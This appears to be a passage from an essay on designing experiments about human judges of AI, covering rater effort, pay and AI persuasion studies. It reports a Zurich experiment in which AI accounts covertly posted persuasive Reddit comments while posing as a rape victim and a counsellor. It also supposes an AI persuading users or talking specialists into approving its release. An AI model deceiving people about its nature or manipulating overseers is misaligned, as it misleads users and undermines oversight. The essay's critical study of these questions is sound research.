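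This argument is persuasive for the release decision. A company can choose six people with care, give them two weeks and make each of them sign the verdict. We can learn almost nothing about how those six will do from the guesses of Prolific participants who wanted to finish in ten minutes. But removing the guesses doesn't make a crowdsourced study a study of specialists, because the participants who tried still lack their knowledge. Effort and training also may not stop people from deferring to the model. Recchia and colleagues suggest that even highly trained judges may presume that a model is competent because somebody is paying them to evaluate it.

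The argument is weaker for the ratings. Irving and Askell themselves say that aligning a very advanced system might take tens of thousands of people and tens of millions of short interactions. Ten million debates at 15 minutes each would take 2.5 million hours. If one person in 50 were good enough to be a superjudge, finding 10,000 would mean testing half a million people.

Irving and Askell worry most that an experiment will make a method seem to work when it doesn't. Testing only excellent judges makes that mistake more likely if ordinary raters will end up using the method. But a method that fails with excellent judges who have plenty of time will probably fail with hurried ones too.

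### Measuring people as they work

The opposite view is that the raters' working conditions are part of the system, so an experiment that removes hurry and boredom measures a system that doesn't exist. Reports from raters give this some support. Ten people who rate AI answers for Google through a contractor told the Guardian that they faced increasingly tight deadlines, according to Slashdot's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions*. The Nation (2025) describes a rater who spent a year as a temporary worker without paid time off. Raters of Google's earlier chatbot, Bard, earned as little as $14 an hour for working at "breakneck speeds", according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*. On Outlier, a platform for this kind of work, two people quoted in AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With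 the Exploitation of Gig Workers* put their real pay at $4 to $5 an hour after counting unpaid training and meetings.

These accounts come from small numbers of workers who chose to speak, and unhappy workers may be more likely to do so. A larger source, AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, draws on a survey of 160 American data workers, but a union co-produced it. These sources are evidence about pay and pressure, but they don't show what share of ratings are careless.

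Low pay on Prolific wouldn't reproduce these conditions. Liu and colleagues paid $18 an hour for judging detective stories, more than some of Bard's raters earned. The larger difference is that a participant on a fixed fee gains by finishing early, whereas a rater on an hourly wage may want to take longer but have a deadline to meet. A researcher who wants to study hurried rating should set a time limit, as Wen and colleagues did, instead of waiting for participants to rush.

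How raters cut corners can matter more than how often they do it. Suppose careful raters prefer a true answer to a false one 80% of the time. If hurried raters choose at random, raters as a whole still choose the true answer more often than not, so training still favours it, though less strongly. But suppose hurried raters choose whichever answer is longer, and the longer answer is true only 30% of the time. If half the ratings are hurried, raters choose the true answer 55% of the time. If 70% are hurried, they choose it 45% of the time, and the company is training its chatbot to give false answers. A researcher who had excluded hurried participants would report 80% and miss the problem.

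Realism is a weak reason to keep Prolific participants' guesses in a study of the release decision. Some of the six specialists may also skim the report the night before the deadline, but a researcher can learn how often that happens only by studying specialists.

### Reaching people and persuading them

Political messages compete for attention, so including participants who ignore them might seem realistic. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) separates two steps that the political scientist John Zaller described in 1992. A person first has to *receive* a message, and can then *accept* it or not. Most experiments on AI persuasion measure only the second step, because the researchers show participants the message.

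Chen and colleagues ran one such experiment with 5,198 people on Prolific. Some watched a three-minute video of a teacher who argued that undocumented immigrants should qualify for the lower college fees that state residents pay. Others chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued for the same policy, and a control group watched an unrelated video. The persuasive video and the chatbot each raised support by about 13 percentage points at first, and about 5 points of that increase remained five weeks later.

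The researchers required participants to watch the video and told them to pay careful attention. They also asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the effect would remain if the video were an unskippable YouTube advert. The median guess was 14%, with a range of 1% to 60%.

People must also agree to talk to a chatbot before it can change their opinions. When Chen and colleagues advertised on Meta's platforms and offered $1 for a chat, 8,253 people saw the advert. It led to 73 conversations in which the user made at least two statements, fewer than one per hundred people. If each conversation moved opinion by 5 points, the average effect on everyone who saw the advert would be about 0.04 points.

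By comparison, if a quarter of Prolific participants ignored the chat, the 5-point effect would shrink only to 3.75. Even a fairly inattentive Prolific sample is much closer to a captive audience than to people scrolling past an advert. Researchers who want to know the effect on the public should measure exposure separately, as Chen and colleagues did, because keeping careless participants in the data accounts for very little of the public's lower exposure.

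Their estimates also show how much can depend on a guess about attention. They estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with video adverts. For the adverts, they used the lowest of the experts' guesses, which was that adverts keep 1% of their experimental effect. An advert costs about 5 cents per view, and at 1% it would persuade one viewer in 2,000. At the median guess of 14%, it would persuade 7 in 1,000, for about $7 each. Adverts become cheaper than any of the chatbot methods once they keep a little over 2% of their effect. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that 1% is cautious and that they assumed no such loss for the chatbot, but the ranking depends on those two choices.

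Exposure is also less of a barrier when people start the conversation themselves. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that the main chatbots had 121 million daily users in March 2025. If one of those chatbots tried to persuade its users, it would not need adverts to reach them, and they would probably read its answers because they had asked for them. The same applies to an AI system that tries to talk a specialist into approving a release. For these risks, the effect on attentive people is the more useful figure.

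### The Reddit experiment

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), by researchers at the University of Zurich, criticizes paid samples more broadly. Crowdworkers are paid and know someone is observing them, so it is unclear how closely their reactions resemble those of people in ordinary life. The researchers therefore ran their experiment on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. Users award a "delta" to commenters who change their view.

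Between November 2024 and March 2025, accounts run largely by AI replied to 1,061 posts without revealing that an AI had written the comments. A computer randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of reply:

| What the AI had to work with | Comments that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| The post alone | 17% |
| The post and a guess at the poster's age, gender, politics and other traits | 18% |
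| Training on comments that had earned deltas | 9% |
| Human comments, for comparison | 3% |

Users who didn't know about the experiment had no reason to please the researchers, which is an advantage over a paid sample. But they had asked strangers to argue with them, so they were probably more attentive than the general public, and we can learn little from them about distracted people. Paid participants also didn't see the same arguments, so we can't conclude that the two groups react differently.

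The comparison with human commenters is weaker than the comparison among the three kinds of AI reply, because nobody randomly assigned posts to a human or an AI. The system also wrote 16 drafts for each post and submitted the one that another model ranked highest, while a human commenter may have quickly written two sentences. As with the paid persuaders, some of the AI's lead may reflect how little the humans tried.

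Another problem is that the researchers dropped deleted posts, which left 478 of the 1,061, and a reply could have influenced whether a user deleted her post. If the three groups were about the same size, the AI earned roughly 70 deltas. Even if none of the deleted posts would have led to a delta, that is about 6.6% of all 1,061 posts, still more than double the human figure.

None of the users had agreed to take part. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the forum's moderators found AI accounts posing as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers replied that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible, that they had checked every comment for harm, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. Casey Fiesler,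 an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University argued that it had harmed the forum, which depends on people trusting that they aren't talking to bots.

The university warned the lead researcher but at first defended publication, saying the risks were minimal and the insights important. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025) reports that the university later promised a detailed investigation and said the researchers had decided not to publish.

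The researchers' defence shows at most that labelling each comment would have spoiled this design. They could have asked the forum's users in advance to accept that some comments over the next few months might come from an AI, then revealed which ones at the end. This would have made some users more suspicious and the results less natural, but nobody would have taken part unknowingly. The moderators told Retraction Watch that they were happy to help researchers who approached them first. Chen and colleagues also studied people outside a paid panel, using adverts that openly invited them to talk to a chatbot.

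### Whether a bonus can stand in for real stakes

Researchers who want participants to behave like accountable professionals often offer a bonus for correct answers. They reason that professionals take care because mistakes have consequences for them, and that a bonus gives mistakes consequences for participants too. Kaur and colleagues think that good incentives can help participants take on the motives of the people whose role they are playing, but they warn that money can replace the stakes of the decision as the main motive.

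Fifty cents is a much smaller incentive than a career. That difference may matter less than it seems, since even the chance to win a month's income did little to reduce mistakes among the students in Nairobi.

Professional stakes also affect which mistakes people try to avoid. Suppose one of the six specialists thinks there is a 30% chance that the new model is dangerous. If any correct verdict earned her the same bonus, she should approve the model, because she would have a 70% chance of being right. If missing a danger would be ten times as bad for her as delaying a safe model, she should refuse whenever the chance of danger is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. Researchers can copy this ratio by deducting $1 for a missed danger and 10 cents for a needless refusal. But they would first have to know the real ratio, and delaying a safe model may be worse for her than missing a danger if her employer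 punishes delay.

A sense of duty and a reputation to protect can also change how people prepare. A specialist who has to defend her verdict for years may spend a week learning the subject, ask a colleague to check her reasoning or refuse to decide without more tests. A participant in a 20-minute session can do none of this, however large her bonus. Giving participants time and letting them consult others may therefore make an experiment on the release decision more realistic than raising their pay would. Professional duty does not guarantee effort, though, since each of six people may assume that the other five have read the appendix.

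A bonus for correct ratings could make an experiment less realistic. If contractors earn the same wage whether or not their ratings are right, the bonus gives participants an incentive that the contractors lack.

### Varying effort on purpose

A researcher who doesn't know which conditions a method will face can test it under several and report each result. Suppose she compares a long debate with a few short quotations from the source:

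| | Hurried judges | Careful judges | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long debate | 58% | 82% | 70% |
| Short quotations | 66% | 74% | 70% |

A study with an equal mix of hurried and careful judges would find no difference between the methods. Reporting the two groups separately shows that debate suits the release decision and quotations suit the ratings. Irving and Askell hope that findings such as "this method beats that one" will hold up better in future than exact accuracy figures. It would be a good sign if the ranking of methods stayed the same at every level of effort, but here the ranking reverses.

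Researchers can't set effort directly, but they can set the pay, time limit, training and number of items in a session. They should assign these at random and label the results by them. Sorting participants afterwards by how hard they seemed to try would bring back the bias of post-treatment exclusion. The label "three minutes, flat fee" is also more useful than "low effort", because a company can compare it with its own working conditions.

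Such results can guide spending on mass rating. Suppose raters earn $14 an hour and are right 65% of the time after one minute and 72% after three. A three-minute rating costs 70 cents. The same money buys three one-minute ratings, and a majority vote among them would also be right about 72% of the time if the raters made their mistakes independently. If hurried raters all favour the longer answer, their mistakes aren't independent, and the company should pay for the extra time.

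The main drawback is the number of participants needed. Detecting that the benefit of AI help changes with effort can take thousands of judgments per group, as the DeepMind example showed, so two well-chosen conditions are usually better than five. With specialists, even two may be too many. If six of them judge 20 past cases each and are right 80% of the time, the margin of error is about 7 points either way, even if every judgment is independent. Splitting the cases between a hurried and an unhurried condition would raise it to about 10 in each condition. With so few people, the researcher may do better to test them only with the time, tools and pressure they will have in their actual work.
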